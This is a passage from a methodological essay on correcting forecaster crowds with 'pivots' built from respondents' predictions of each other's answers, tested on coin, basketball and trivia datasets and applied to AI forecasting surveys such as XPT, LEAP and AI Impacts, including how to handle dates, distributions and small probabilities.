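The basketball gains look smaller beside the coin results than they should, because the two tasks were scored differently. Rilling compared each coin forecast with the coin's true probability of heads, so a perfect forecaster would have had no error. Nobody knows a team's true probability of winning, so the basketball forecasts could be compared only with who won. If every game had a favourite with a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who always gave the favourite 70% would still have a typical error of 0.46. Much of the basketball error therefore comes from luck, which no method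 of combining forecasts can remove.

The size of the gap gives another view of how much the pivots did. Rilling doesn't report it, but it follows from the other figures. Within a dataset, the average squared error of a pivot of size ψ is

E² + G²(ψ − ψ*)²,

where ψ* is the oracle pivot, E is the typical error it leaves and G is the typical size of the gap. The crowd mean is the case ψ = 0, so its error can be used to solve for G. In the round of 16, G comes to about 2.4 percentage points. The minimal pivot therefore typically moved a forecast by 2.4 points and the neutral pivot by about 5. In the round of 64, the gap was roughly 3 points, though rounding in the published errors makes that figure less certain.

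The gap was not much larger for the symmetric coins, at 3.7 points, but it predicted the crowd's errors far better there. Choosing the pivot with hindsight would have removed 56% of the mean's squared error for those coins, compared with about 10% for basketball's round of 16 and between 1% and 2% for its round of 64.

Of the tasks in the table, basketball is the most like forecasting AI, but the games were soon over, whereas AI surveys cover events that may be decades away. None of the twelve datasets includes technical specialists answering questions about their own subject, and none includes questions whose answer is a date. Basketball is most similar to AI questions that will have a yes-or-no answer within a year or so, such as whether a model will reach a certain benchmark score by December. The evidence suggests that pivoting would bring a small improvement on those questions, but it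 offers little guidance about a forecast for 2047.

### What the oracle pivots show

For each dataset, Rilling calculated the oracle pivot as

ψ* = Σ(f̄ − ḡ)(θ − f̄) / Σ(f̄ − ḡ)²,

where θ is the true answer and each sum runs over all the questions. The formula compares how far the crowd mean should have moved on each question, θ − f̄, with the gap. If the mean always needed to move by exactly three times the gap, the oracle pivot would be 3. Since it depends on the true answers, an organiser can calculate it only when there is nothing left to forecast.

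All twelve oracle pivots were above 1, nine were above 2, and six were above 5. Rilling concludes that even the neutral pivot usually corrects too little. In a large crowd that followed the model exactly, the oracle pivot would be 1/x, where x is the private share. The pivot of 7.8 for groceries would then imply a private share of 0.13, and the pivot of 1.5 for the symmetric coins would imply 0.66. None of these implied shares is as low as the 0.05 that is possible for LEAP. They are only rough guides, because the oracle pivot also responds to other faults, such as underconfidence or a tendency to guess too low, whenever the gap points in the right direction.

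The formula for squared error also explains why the neutral pivot beat the mean every time. Error increases equally on either side of the oracle pivot, so any pivot smaller than twice the oracle pivot improves on the mean. The lowest oracle pivot was 1.49, for the nested coins, so every pivot up to about 2.97 would have beaten the mean on all twelve datasets. The neutral pivot beats the minimal pivot whenever the oracle pivot is above 1.5, halfway between the two. Only the nested coins had an oracle pivot below 1.5, and the minimal pivot was more accurate on them by a hundredth of a point.

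The best pivot size varied too much from task to task for organisers to settle on a pivot of 4 or 5. It varied even between two rounds of the same basketball tournament, where the oracle pivot was 5.7 in the round of 16 and 1.6 in the round of 64. Applying the 5.7 pivot to the round of 64 would have produced a typical error of about 0.45, worse than the crowd mean's 0.434. On the symmetric coins, the same pivot would have produced a typical error of about 16 points, more than twice that of the mean.

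Chance also affects these estimates, since the larger basketball figure comes from 24 games and the grocery figure from ten items. Rilling used the same answers to choose each oracle pivot and to measure its error, so the last column of the table is a best case that an organiser couldn't expect to match on new questions.

Even the oracle pivot, which is the best case, leaves most of the error for many tasks. It reduces the typical error for calories by 16%, from 419 to 353. For basketball, it reduces the error by 5% in the round of 16 and by less than 1% in the round of 64. A high oracle pivot therefore shows that a larger correction would have helped, though the improvement may be small.

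### Small crowds

To test how the number of respondents affects performance, Rilling drew random crowds of different sizes from each dataset and averaged the results over a thousand crowds of each size. The neutral pivot did poorly in crowds of about five but improved quickly as crowds grew.

In a small crowd, the gap is mostly noise. If the difference between a person's forecast and their peer prediction has a standard deviation of ten points, the measured gap for five people has a standard error of 4.5 points. That is larger than the typical gap in any of the coin experiments, and the neutral pivot doubles the standard error to 9 points. The largest AI surveys have enough respondents to avoid this problem, but a few specialists on one topic would be too few.

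### A less favourable test

The minimal pivot did worse in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2019), which tested ways of combining forecasts on 14 datasets. The researchers were promoting a different method. They use "peer prediction" to mean methods that score people by comparing their answers with those of others, not a respondent's guess about the average.

Their method tries to find the most accurate forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes. Each person receives a *peer assessment score* based on their answers to many questions. One way to calculate it is to build a stand-in for the true outcome from the other participants' forecasts, estimate how often the stand-in is wrong, and adjust each person's accuracy score for those errors. Another is to give higher scores to people whose answers agree with other participants' answers more often than they would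 by chance. The analyst then averages the forecasts of the top 10% of forecasters, or of the top ten people if that is more.

Wang and colleagues could test the minimal pivot on only seven of the 14 datasets, because the others lacked the peer predictions that pivoting needs. They scored each method by doubling the squared error of its probabilities and averaging over the questions, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The minimal pivot beat the crowd mean on four datasets, by just 0.001 on one of them, and did worse on the other three.

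| Dataset | People | Crowd mean | Minimal pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1a | 51 | 0.452 | 0.425 |
| M1b | 32 | 0.347 | 0.251 |
| M1c | 33 | 0.347 | 0.232 |
| M2 | 39 | 0.480 | 0.479 |
| M3 | 25 | 0.441 | 0.471 |
| M4a | 20 | 0.473 | 0.609 |
| M4b | 20 | 0.333 | 0.491 |

The minimal pivot's average score on these datasets was 0.423, worse than the mean's 0.410, although Wang and colleagues write that it generally did better than the other standard methods they tried. On M4a, the minimal pivot did worse than answering 50% to every question.

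The three losses came in the three smallest crowds, which fits Rilling's finding about crowd size. The datasets also differ in subject, so size may not be the reason. Not all of them follow the procedure that pivoting assumes. In the first three, participants judged, for each of the 50 US states, whether the largest city is the capital. In the original version of that experiment, they chose true or false and guessed what percentage of the others would agree with them, so the gap compared votes instead of probabilities.

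These results help answer the question that the trivia data left open. Wang and colleagues also tested a standard method for making probabilities more extreme, and it did worse than the crowd mean on all seven datasets. A general push away from 50% therefore can't explain the minimal pivot's large gains on M1b and M1c. The peer predictions must have shown which answers to push and in which direction.

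Peer assessment scores did better overall. The version that measures how strongly people's answers are related, combined with a simple average of the top forecasters' predictions, had a mean score of 0.321 across the seven datasets. It was significantly more accurate than the minimal pivot on five of them and significantly less accurate on none. Across all 14 datasets, it significantly beat the crowd mean on ten and lost to it on one.

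This success may not carry over to forecasters who share most of their sources. The theory behind the scores assumes that, once the outcome is fixed, one person's evidence is independent of another's, and a widely read report violates that assumption. If many respondents rely on the same misleading report across several questions, they will agree with each other and can earn high scores, and the analyst may then discard the people who weren't misled. The method also needs each person to answer many questions. Wang and colleagues dropped anyone with fewer than 15 forecasts.

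The seven datasets without peer predictions (guesses about what the other forecasters would say) come from the Good Judgment Project and the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, year-long contests in which between 87 and 3,086 people forecast real events, some of them months ahead. These forecasts would have been a better guide to AI surveys than the data on coins, groceries or trivia, but no pivoting method can be tested on them without peer predictions.

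## What AI surveys have asked about other people's forecasts

A pivot requires forecasters to predict their own crowd's current forecasts on the same question. Several AI surveys have asked people what others think, but mostly in forms that a pivot can't use. XPT came closest, because its participants forecast long-range risks and also predicted each other's answers. LEAP asks its panellists to predict how the panel will vote years from now, rather than what it currently forecasts.

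### Paying people to predict each other

XPT asked about other people's forecasts because nobody can reward accuracy any time soon on a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers. If you expect the others to research a question carefully, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

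*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method in two studies. In the first, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by getting close to the actual outcomes, and another by getting close to the forecasts of 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a random draw.

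The researchers measured errors on a standardised scale, where lower scores are better and the control group's average is zero. The median score was −0.53 for the group paid to match outcomes and −0.52 for the group paid to match superforecasters, which was not a significant difference. Both groups did significantly better than the control group, whose median was −0.34. On a second measure, which used the whole range that people gave for each quantity, the group paid to match outcomes did slightly better than the group paid to match superforecasters, scoring −0.61 against −0.51.

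These results support reciprocal scoring as a way to make people try hard, but they don't provide the data for a pivot. Participants gave only one forecast for each quantity, so we can't compare a person's own forecast with their prediction of other people's forecasts. Those paid to match the superforecasters were also predicting a better-informed group. For new COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June 2021, their median forecast was about 122,000, compared with about 118,000 in the group paid to match the outcome. The superforecasters' own median was 75,000.

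People gave nearly the same answer whether they were predicting the outcome or the superforecasters' forecasts. This is reasonable, because if you think someone knows everything you know and more, your best guess at their forecast is your own. A pivot instead requires predictions about a crowd that includes people who know less.

In the second study, in August 2020, two teams, each of about a dozen forecasters with strong records, predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under current policies and under 13 hypothetical changes, such as a federal mask mandate. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that is never adopted, so the researchers paid each forecaster for getting close to the other team's median. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by predicted lives saved in 2020 were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

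The teams' forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. The policy rankings may still have been right, but the low forecasts show why agreement between teams is weak evidence of accuracy. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for repeating any error those sources shared.

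### What XPT participants predicted

XPT used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. This is close to the information required for a pivot. If the predictions were of each group's mean, an organiser could average them, weighted by group size, to get a peer prediction for the whole crowd.

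A pivot can't be calculated from the Forecasting Research Institute's tables of AI-risk forecasts, because they give the medians of people's own forecasts but not the average of their predictions about others' forecasts. The institute's *xpt-lib*, a public release of the tournament's data and code, has a file of anonymised forecasts. It is unclear from the release's description whether the file includes predictions about other participants. If it does, anyone could calculate a pivot for XPT.

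Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, but the pivoting model predicts such a pattern even if everyone reasons correctly. People with unusually alarming evidence should expect others to have somewhat alarming evidence too, and so overestimate their forecasts. People with unusually reassuring evidence should underestimate them. In a large crowd, these errors cancel out.

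A pivot goes wrong if the peer predictions' deviations from the model don't cancel out. In XPT, 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters forecast the probability of AI catastrophe. Suppose the experts' peer predictions were five percentage points higher than the model implies, while the superforecasters' matched the model. The mean peer prediction would be 1.3 points too high, so the neutral pivot would be 2.5 points too low, which is more than the superforecasters' median forecast of 2.13%.

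The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower risk estimates for every source of risk in the tournament. The next table shows median forecasts for AI by 2100. "Best predictors" are participants in the top fifth for reciprocal scores. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction means a human population below 5,000.

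| Group | Catastrophe caused by AI | Extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters (88) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Best predictors among superforecasters (16) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts (30 for catastrophe, 29 for extinction) | 12% | 3% |
| Best predictors among AI experts (5) | 3% | 0.24% |

The pivoting model gives a reason to put more trust in the forecasts of people who are best at predicting what others will forecast. In that model, a person's peer prediction differs from the crowd mean by x(f − t̄), where f is their own forecast. In a large crowd whose private evidence is right on average, t̄ is the truth. Each person's error in predicting the crowd mean is then x times the error in their own forecast, so the people who predict the crowd best are also the best forecasters.

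With a small private share, however, the relationship would be hard to detect. If x is 0.05, someone who is ten years wrong about a date is only six months wrong about the crowd mean. Knowing the other participants could easily matter more. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who often discuss forecasts together. They were better than experts at predicting superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting experts' forecasts.

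Other evidence on this is mixed. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scoring people on how well they predict the crowd has identified good forecasters almost as well as scoring them on outcomes. But the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that accuracy on XPT's short-range questions did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. So the best predictors' low forecasts may reflect knowledge of the other participants more than knowledge of AI.

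### Predicting a vote in 2030

LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. The survey asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, rather than how probable each scenario was. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

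The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard objected in November 2025 that a predicted share of votes is not a probability (*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*). For example, a forecast that Joe Biden will get 55% of the vote does not mean he has a 55% chance of winning.

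The blogger titotal raised the argument with the institute and explained it in more detail. In an example adapted from that explanation, someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of panellists to choose "rapid", and otherwise they expect 20% to choose it. They should therefore predict that 36% of panellists will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%).

Even this answer depends on how the organisers score it. LEAP uses squared error, which rewards giving the average of the possible vote shares. If LEAP used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that is the more likely result. Few people will work this out in the middle of a long survey, and some probably just gave their probability of rapid progress. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said he had misread the question.

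By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to say the rapid scenario matches best. The institute defended asking about the panel, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a definite result to score. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, added that predictions about a group of experts can be useful even from someone whose own views never change.

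These are good reasons to include such a question, but a single answer can't show separately what a person expects from AI and what they expect from the panel. As titotal notes, someone who trusts the panel and gives rapid progress a 50% chance could give the same answer as someone who thinks the panellists will choose at random. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding questions about the panel that LEAP can score.

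The predicted vote can't serve as ḡ either, because it concerns what panellists will say after five more years of evidence. Suppose a survey also asked for people's own probability of rapid progress, and everyone said 15% because nobody had private information. If they expected 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" after rapid progress and 13% otherwise, they would predict a vote of 23%. An organiser who used 23% as the mean peer prediction would find a gap of −8 points. The minimal pivot would then give 7% and the neutral pivot −1%, which is impossible. A proper peer prediction would be 15%, so the gap would be zero.

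LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same limitation, because it didn't ask experts to guess what other panellists are forecasting today. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panellists would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% and 2050. These answers combine beliefs about AI with beliefs about how quickly a panel would recognise AGI.

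LEAP could still pivot both sets of answers by treating them as forecasts. It would need to add a question such as "What average vote share will the other panellists predict in this survey?" If the pivot worked, it would give a better estimate of the 2030 vote, but not an estimate of the probability of rapid progress.

### Asking researchers about their field

The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and colleagues ran in 2022, asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a series of controversial statements. The same survey asked them to predict how many of the other respondents would agree.

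Most of the statements were opinions that no later event will settle, and respondents gave levels of agreement instead of probabilities. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. 17% agreed, but respondents had predicted that 47% would. Applying the minimal pivot to these figures gives −13%, which is meaningless because the share of people who agree with a statement is not a forecast of whether it is true.

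Specialists in one field overestimated the share of their colleagues who believed in scaling by 30 percentage points. If respondents to an AI survey are as wrong about each other's forecasts, pivoting will also carry that error into the pooled estimate.

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machine intelligence would arrive. They answered in words, such as "a moderate amount", which don't show how many years apart the two forecasts are or which is earlier. Someone who forecasts 2040 and disagrees "a lot" might think the typical researcher would say 2030 or 2080.

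### How mistakes about colleagues change the estimate

Suppose every respondent's peer prediction is wrong by the same amount, δ, in addition to whatever the model implies. The mean peer prediction becomes ḡ + δ, and the pivoted estimate becomes

f̄ + ψ(f̄ − ḡ − δ) = f̄ + ψ(f̄ − ḡ) − ψδ.

This error in the mean peer prediction shifts the minimal pivot's estimate by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the neutral pivot's by twice as much. Adding respondents doesn't reduce the error, because they all make the same mistake. The next table applies this to the earlier milestone, where the crowd mean is 2042, the correct mean peer prediction is 2045 and the true date is 2036.

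| Common error in peer predictions | Mean peer prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years too early | 2040 | 2044 | 2046 |
| Three years too early | 2042 | 2042 | 2042 |
| None | 2045 | 2039 | 2036 |
| Three years too late | 2048 | 2036 | 2030 |

AI researchers might well make the mistake in the table's top row. If they overestimate their colleagues' faith in scaling, as the NLP researchers did, they will probably expect their colleagues' forecasts to be earlier than they are. The pivot will then be too late. In this example, an error of five years is enough to move both pivots in the wrong direction.

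When the private share is smaller, a smaller mistake of this kind is enough to hide the gap. If x is 0.05, the gap in the milestone example would be completely hidden if respondents thought their colleagues' forecasts were seven months earlier than they should expect.

A different mistake is to project one's own view onto others. Suppose each person should give the peer prediction g, but moves it a fraction λ of the way towards their own forecast and answers (1 − λ)g + λf. Averaging over the crowd and subtracting from the crowd mean gives a gap of

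f̄ − [(1 − λ)ḡ + λf̄] = (1 − λ)(f̄ − ḡ).

If λ is one half, the gap in the milestone example shrinks from three years to one and a half, and the neutral pivot gives 2039, the same as the minimal pivot without projection. Projection makes a pivot too small but doesn't reverse its direction, so it is less dangerous than a common error. It may also partly explain why the oracle pivots in past experiments were often well above 2.

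Showing respondents the crowd's forecast closes the gap if they all repeat it. If a third of them repeat it, and that third is otherwise typical of the crowd, the gap shrinks by a third. This is a problem for tournaments built around discussion, although participants may encounter fewer of the others than the format suggests. Peter McCluskey, an XPT superforecaster quoted in *The Extinction Tournament*, was aware of only a small fraction of the 169 participants. An organiser who wants both discussion and a pivot should collect both answers before the discussion starts.

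### Paying for agreement

Paying people to predict others' forecasts can distort their own if a single answer has to serve both purposes. Karger and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who has read an important article in a language few others know. If she expects the other team to miss it, she will earn more by leaving it out of her forecast.

Their remedy is to use large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so she should take it into account. This works less well for a laboratory's unpublished results, because if each person has a 1% chance of learning of a result, there is a 61% chance that the whole team will miss it.

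In their theoretical model, paying forecasters to match others doesn't distort their forecasts, but the model leaves out shared information. Each forecaster has only one independent signal, which is their best guess at both the truth and the others' average. When people share information, the two guesses differ, and a payment for matching others pulls forecasts towards the shared information.

We can calculate the effect for a crowd made up entirely of mavens. Each maven's honest forecast lies a fraction w of the way from the shared value s to her private clue. Suppose she gives weight r to matching the others and 1 − r to being right, and that everyone's reported forecast ends up a fraction k of the way from s to their clue. She expects other people's clues to average a fraction w of the way from s to hers, so she expects their reports to average a fraction kw. Balancing her two aims, she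 reports a forecast a fraction (1 − r)w + r·kw of the way. Since everyone does the same, this fraction must equal k, and therefore

k = (1 − r)w / (1 − rw).

In the milestone example, w is one half. If people care equally about matching others and being right, k is one third, and the crowd mean moves from 2042 to 2044. The mean peer prediction is then 2046, which makes the pivots worse too, with the minimal pivot giving 2042 instead of 2039 and the neutral pivot giving 2040 instead of 2036. If people care only about matching others, k is zero and everyone reports the shared date of 2048.

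There is some evidence that people don't always report exactly what they believe. In an anonymous survey after the COVID-19 policy study, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven put the average difference between their reports and their beliefs at about 15%.

Asking for two separate answers, as XPT did, removes most of this incentive. For a question about 2100, the organiser can pay only for the peer prediction, so people have no financial reason to distort their own forecast, but also no direct reward for working on it. This lack of reward is a smaller problem than paying them to repeat what everyone already knows.

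### A wording and a test

An AI survey could collect what a pivot needs with two questions:

1. What will be the highest score, from 0% to 100%, that any AI model has achieved on this benchmark by 31 December 2027? Give your best single estimate.
2. The other people taking this survey are answering question 1 now. What do you expect the mean of their answers to be? Predict what they will say, even if you think they are wrong.

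The survey should describe who is taking part, for example "about 300 AI researchers and 60 superforecasters", so that everyone has the same group in mind. It can show background figures, but it should not show earlier forecasts or a running average. After someone answers, the survey could restate the answer, for example "You expect other people's forecasts to average six points higher than yours", to catch people who misread the second question. When the first question asks for the probability of an event, the second question should ask for the average probability that others will give, not the percentage of people who will say yes.

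LEAP could add the second question to some of its monthly surveys with little extra work. Asking about benchmarks that resolve within a year would test the correction on specialists answering questions about their own subject. Once the scores were known, the organisers could calculate the oracle pivot. They should avoid benchmarks on which models already score close to 100%, because the crowd's forecast is unlikely to be far off.

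Estimating the oracle pivot well would probably take dozens of questions. On the four benchmarks in the AI Digest survey scored in percent, the median forecasts had a typical error of about 12 points. If the mean forecasts do similarly, the gap is typically three points (about the same as in the basketball and symmetric coin experiments), and the questions are independent, then the standard error of the oracle pivot is roughly 12 / (3√N) for N questions. That gives a standard error of 1 with 16 questions, which is barely enough to distinguish a pivot of 2 from no pivot, and 0.5 with 64 questions.

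One better model can raise the scores on all the benchmark questions, though, so the questions are not independent. If the misses have a correlation of 0.2 and the gaps all point the same way, 64 questions provide only about as much information as five independent ones, and the standard error is 1.8. The organisers would therefore need to repeat the test over several years. They could also add questions that depend less on how good the best model is, such as questions about electricity use or new laws, but they would first have to put all the errors on a common scale.

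The individual answers could be used to check for projection. In the pivoting model, plotting each person's peer prediction against their own forecast gives a straight line with slope x. Projection raises the slope to x + λ(1 − x). A slope close to 1 would suggest that people had mostly repeated their own forecasts, though random errors in those forecasts would flatten the line and could hide some of the projection.

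If the oracle pivot were above 1, both the minimal and the neutral pivot would have beaten the crowd mean. A value near zero would mean that the peer predictions contained no useful correction, and a negative value would mean that the gap pointed in the wrong direction. The organisers should then choose a pivot size from the first year's results and publish it before the second year's outcomes are known. Success in the second year would justify using that pivot on similar short-range questions, but it would be weaker evidence for using it on a forecast about 2047, because respondents may have much less private information about that.

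## Applying a pivot to dates, probabilities and whole distributions

An organiser who has collected peer predictions can't always put them straight into a pivot. Rilling's theorem concerns the mean of a quantity, but AI surveys mostly report medians, quartiles, very small probabilities and dates that apply only if an event happens. With these inputs, the formulas can produce a date in the past or a negative probability.

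### Dates for something that may never happen

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panellists about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined this as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this happened, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

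The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional, so their unconditional chance by that date is lower. As an illustration, treating the experts' medians as one person's forecast and multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises steadily between the last two dates, it reaches 50% in about 2057.

The panel's real unconditional forecast could be different, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes before 2100, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. But the experts' own unconditional chances for 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 20%, with a median of 28.5%.

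A pivot requires a mean, and this forecast has no mean date because it assigns a fifth of the probability to AGI coming after 2100 or never, and "never" has no date to average. Entering 3000 instead of 2200 for that fifth would make the mean 160 years later.

Each expert's date, conditional on the event happening, has a mean, but a plain average of those means gives too much weight to experts who doubt that the event will happen. Suppose one expert gives AGI a 90% chance this century and expects it in 2040 if it comes, while another gives it 10% and expects it in 2090. The plain average of their dates is 2065. Weighting each date by the probability its expert gives to AGI puts nine-tenths of the weight on 2040, so the pooled conditional mean is 2045.

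Leaving "never" out of the questionnaire only hides the problem. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would first have subjective experience, such as pleasure or pain. Some gave years, with no option to answer "never", although the median researcher put the chance of "never" at 10%.

A better solution is to pivot the probability that the event will have happened by a fixed year. Every answer then lies between 0% and 100%, so the mean always exists, and someone who thinks the event may never happen simply gives probabilities that stay below 100%. Suppose the LEAP figures were the panel's average probabilities, and that panellists had expected those averages to be 15%, 34% and 55%:

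| By the year | Average forecast | Average peer prediction | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 2050 | 40% | 34% | 46% | 52% |
| 2065 | 60% | 55% | 65% | 70% |

The date at which AGI becomes as likely as not moves from about 2057 to 2053 with the minimal pivot and to 2049 with the neutral pivot.

### How the surveys combine people's distributions

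AI Impacts already averages probabilities in this way, although it reports the result as a date. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* fits a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs, then averages everyone's probabilities at every year. The reported date, 2047, is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%.

The alternative is to average the years that people give for each probability. Suppose one expert is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2035 and another is certain of 2065. Averaging their years gives certainty about 2050, which neither thinks possible. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance of each expert's date. The mean date is 2050 either way, but only averaging the probabilities preserves the disagreement.

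A few enormous answers can make the mean year useless. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts data, in which respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. A pivot of that mean would depend almost entirely on a handful of respondents.

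The problem also appears with less extreme answers. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the median researcher gave 2050 as the year by which AI subjective experience was 50% likely, but the mean was 2101 and the standard deviation was 207 years. If half of the 582 researchers answered this version, the mean has a standard error of about 12 years, which could easily hide the gap that a pivot relies on.

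Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same curve whether we take it across years or across probabilities. How the curves are combined matters more than the shape fitted to each person's answers. A gamma distribution can't always pass through three points, and one respondent's 90% chance within 150 years became 99.98% on the fitted curve. But replacing the gamma distributions with curves that fit every answer exactly made little difference to the combined forecast.

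LEAP also takes the median of experts' quartiles. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the median expert gave a lower quartile of 9%, a median of 18% and an upper quartile of 28%. This range describes a typical expert's uncertainty and leaves out most of the disagreement between experts.

To include both, Murphy and colleagues also fit a distribution to each expert's quartiles and average the distributions, using weights that make the panel more representative of the experts they wanted to sample. They use a beta distribution for quantities limited on both sides, such as percentages, and a gamma distribution for those limited on only one. The middle half of the combined distribution for work hours runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. They warn that the tails are less reliable, because the experts gave no estimates below their lower quartile or above their upper one,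 and that the combined distribution isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast.

Pivoting a whole distribution requires peer predictions for the whole distribution. Guessing everyone else's entire curve would be a lot of work for respondents, but they could reasonably guess the average probability at two or three fixed years. An organiser who pivots only at those years doesn't need to fit any curves.

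### Years or proportions

If a survey has already asked for dates, the organiser must choose a scale for the pivot. Suppose a 2026 survey finds a median forecast of 2050 and a median peer prediction of 2056. Leaving aside for now the problem with using medians, the forecast is six years earlier than the peer prediction, so the minimal pivot gives 2044 and the neutral pivot gives 2038.

We could instead compare waiting times from 2026. People expect to wait 24 years and think others expect to wait 30, a ratio of 0.8. Pivoting the logarithm of the waiting time multiplies the 24-year forecast by this ratio once for the minimal pivot and twice for the neutral pivot. The waits become 19.2 and 15.4 years, so the dates are about 2045 and 2041.

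The two scales differ much more when the gap is large. If the peer prediction were 2080, pivoting in years would give 2020 and 1990, which are before the survey. Pivoting the logarithm would give about 2037 and 2031. Pivoting the logarithm can never produce a date in the past, because it multiplies a positive waiting time by a positive number.

That doesn't make the logarithm correct. The pivoting model requires the best estimate to be a weighted average of the pieces of evidence, and which scale satisfies this depends on the kind of error in the evidence. Suppose people expect AI to need eight more doublings of some capability, and their shared source gives three years per doubling when the true figure is two. The shared forecast is then 24 years instead of 16, an error of eight years. With 16 doublings to go, the error would be 16 years. Errors like these grow in proportion to the waiting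 time, which favours the logarithm. Evidence about a construction schedule, however, might be wrong by two years whether the opening is five years away or ten, which favours plain years.

We can't tell from the theory which kind of evidence dominates forecasts of AI, and none of the datasets on which Rilling tested pivoting included forecasts of dates. The year from which we start counting also matters a little on the logarithmic scale, since starting from 2000 instead of 2026 would change the neutral pivot from 2041 to 2040.

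Using logarithms also affects how the organiser should word the peer question. If a respondent expects one colleague to say 10 years and another to say 90, the ordinary mean is 50, but averaging the logarithms and converting back to years gives 30. An organiser who averages the logarithms of people's own forecasts and compares the result with their guesses about the ordinary mean will therefore find a gap even if everyone predicts their colleagues perfectly. Asking respondents to guess the median avoids this, because taking logarithms doesn't change which forecast is in the middle.

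### Small probabilities

Forecasts of catastrophe are close to zero, where the choice of scale matters most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports LEAP forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is slow up to 2030, the median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

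If experts had forecast 5% but expected the others to say 9%, the minimal pivot would be 2 × 5 − 9 = 1%, and the neutral pivot would be 3 × 5 − 2 × 9 = −3%, which is impossible. The minimal pivot is negative whenever the peer prediction is more than twice the forecast, and the neutral pivot is negative whenever it is more than 1.5 times the forecast. For a forecast of 0.08%, any peer prediction above 0.12% makes the neutral pivot negative, so rounding the peer prediction to 0.1% or 1% could easily determine whether the pivot is negative.

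The simplest repair is *clipping*, which replaces any result below 0% with 0% and any result above 100% with 100%. This can only reduce the squared error, because the true answer can't lie outside that range. But a probability of 0% means the event can't happen, and a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe shouldn't treat it as impossible because of a four-point gap. Clipping at a small positive number instead still requires choosing that number, which could be 1% or 0.01%.

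Another repair is to pivot in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 5% chance corresponds to odds of about 0.053, which is 0.53 times the odds of about 0.099 for a 9% chance. The minimal pivot therefore multiplies the 5% odds by 0.53 once, and the neutral pivot multiplies them by 0.53 twice. Converting back gives probabilities of about 2.7% and 1.5%.

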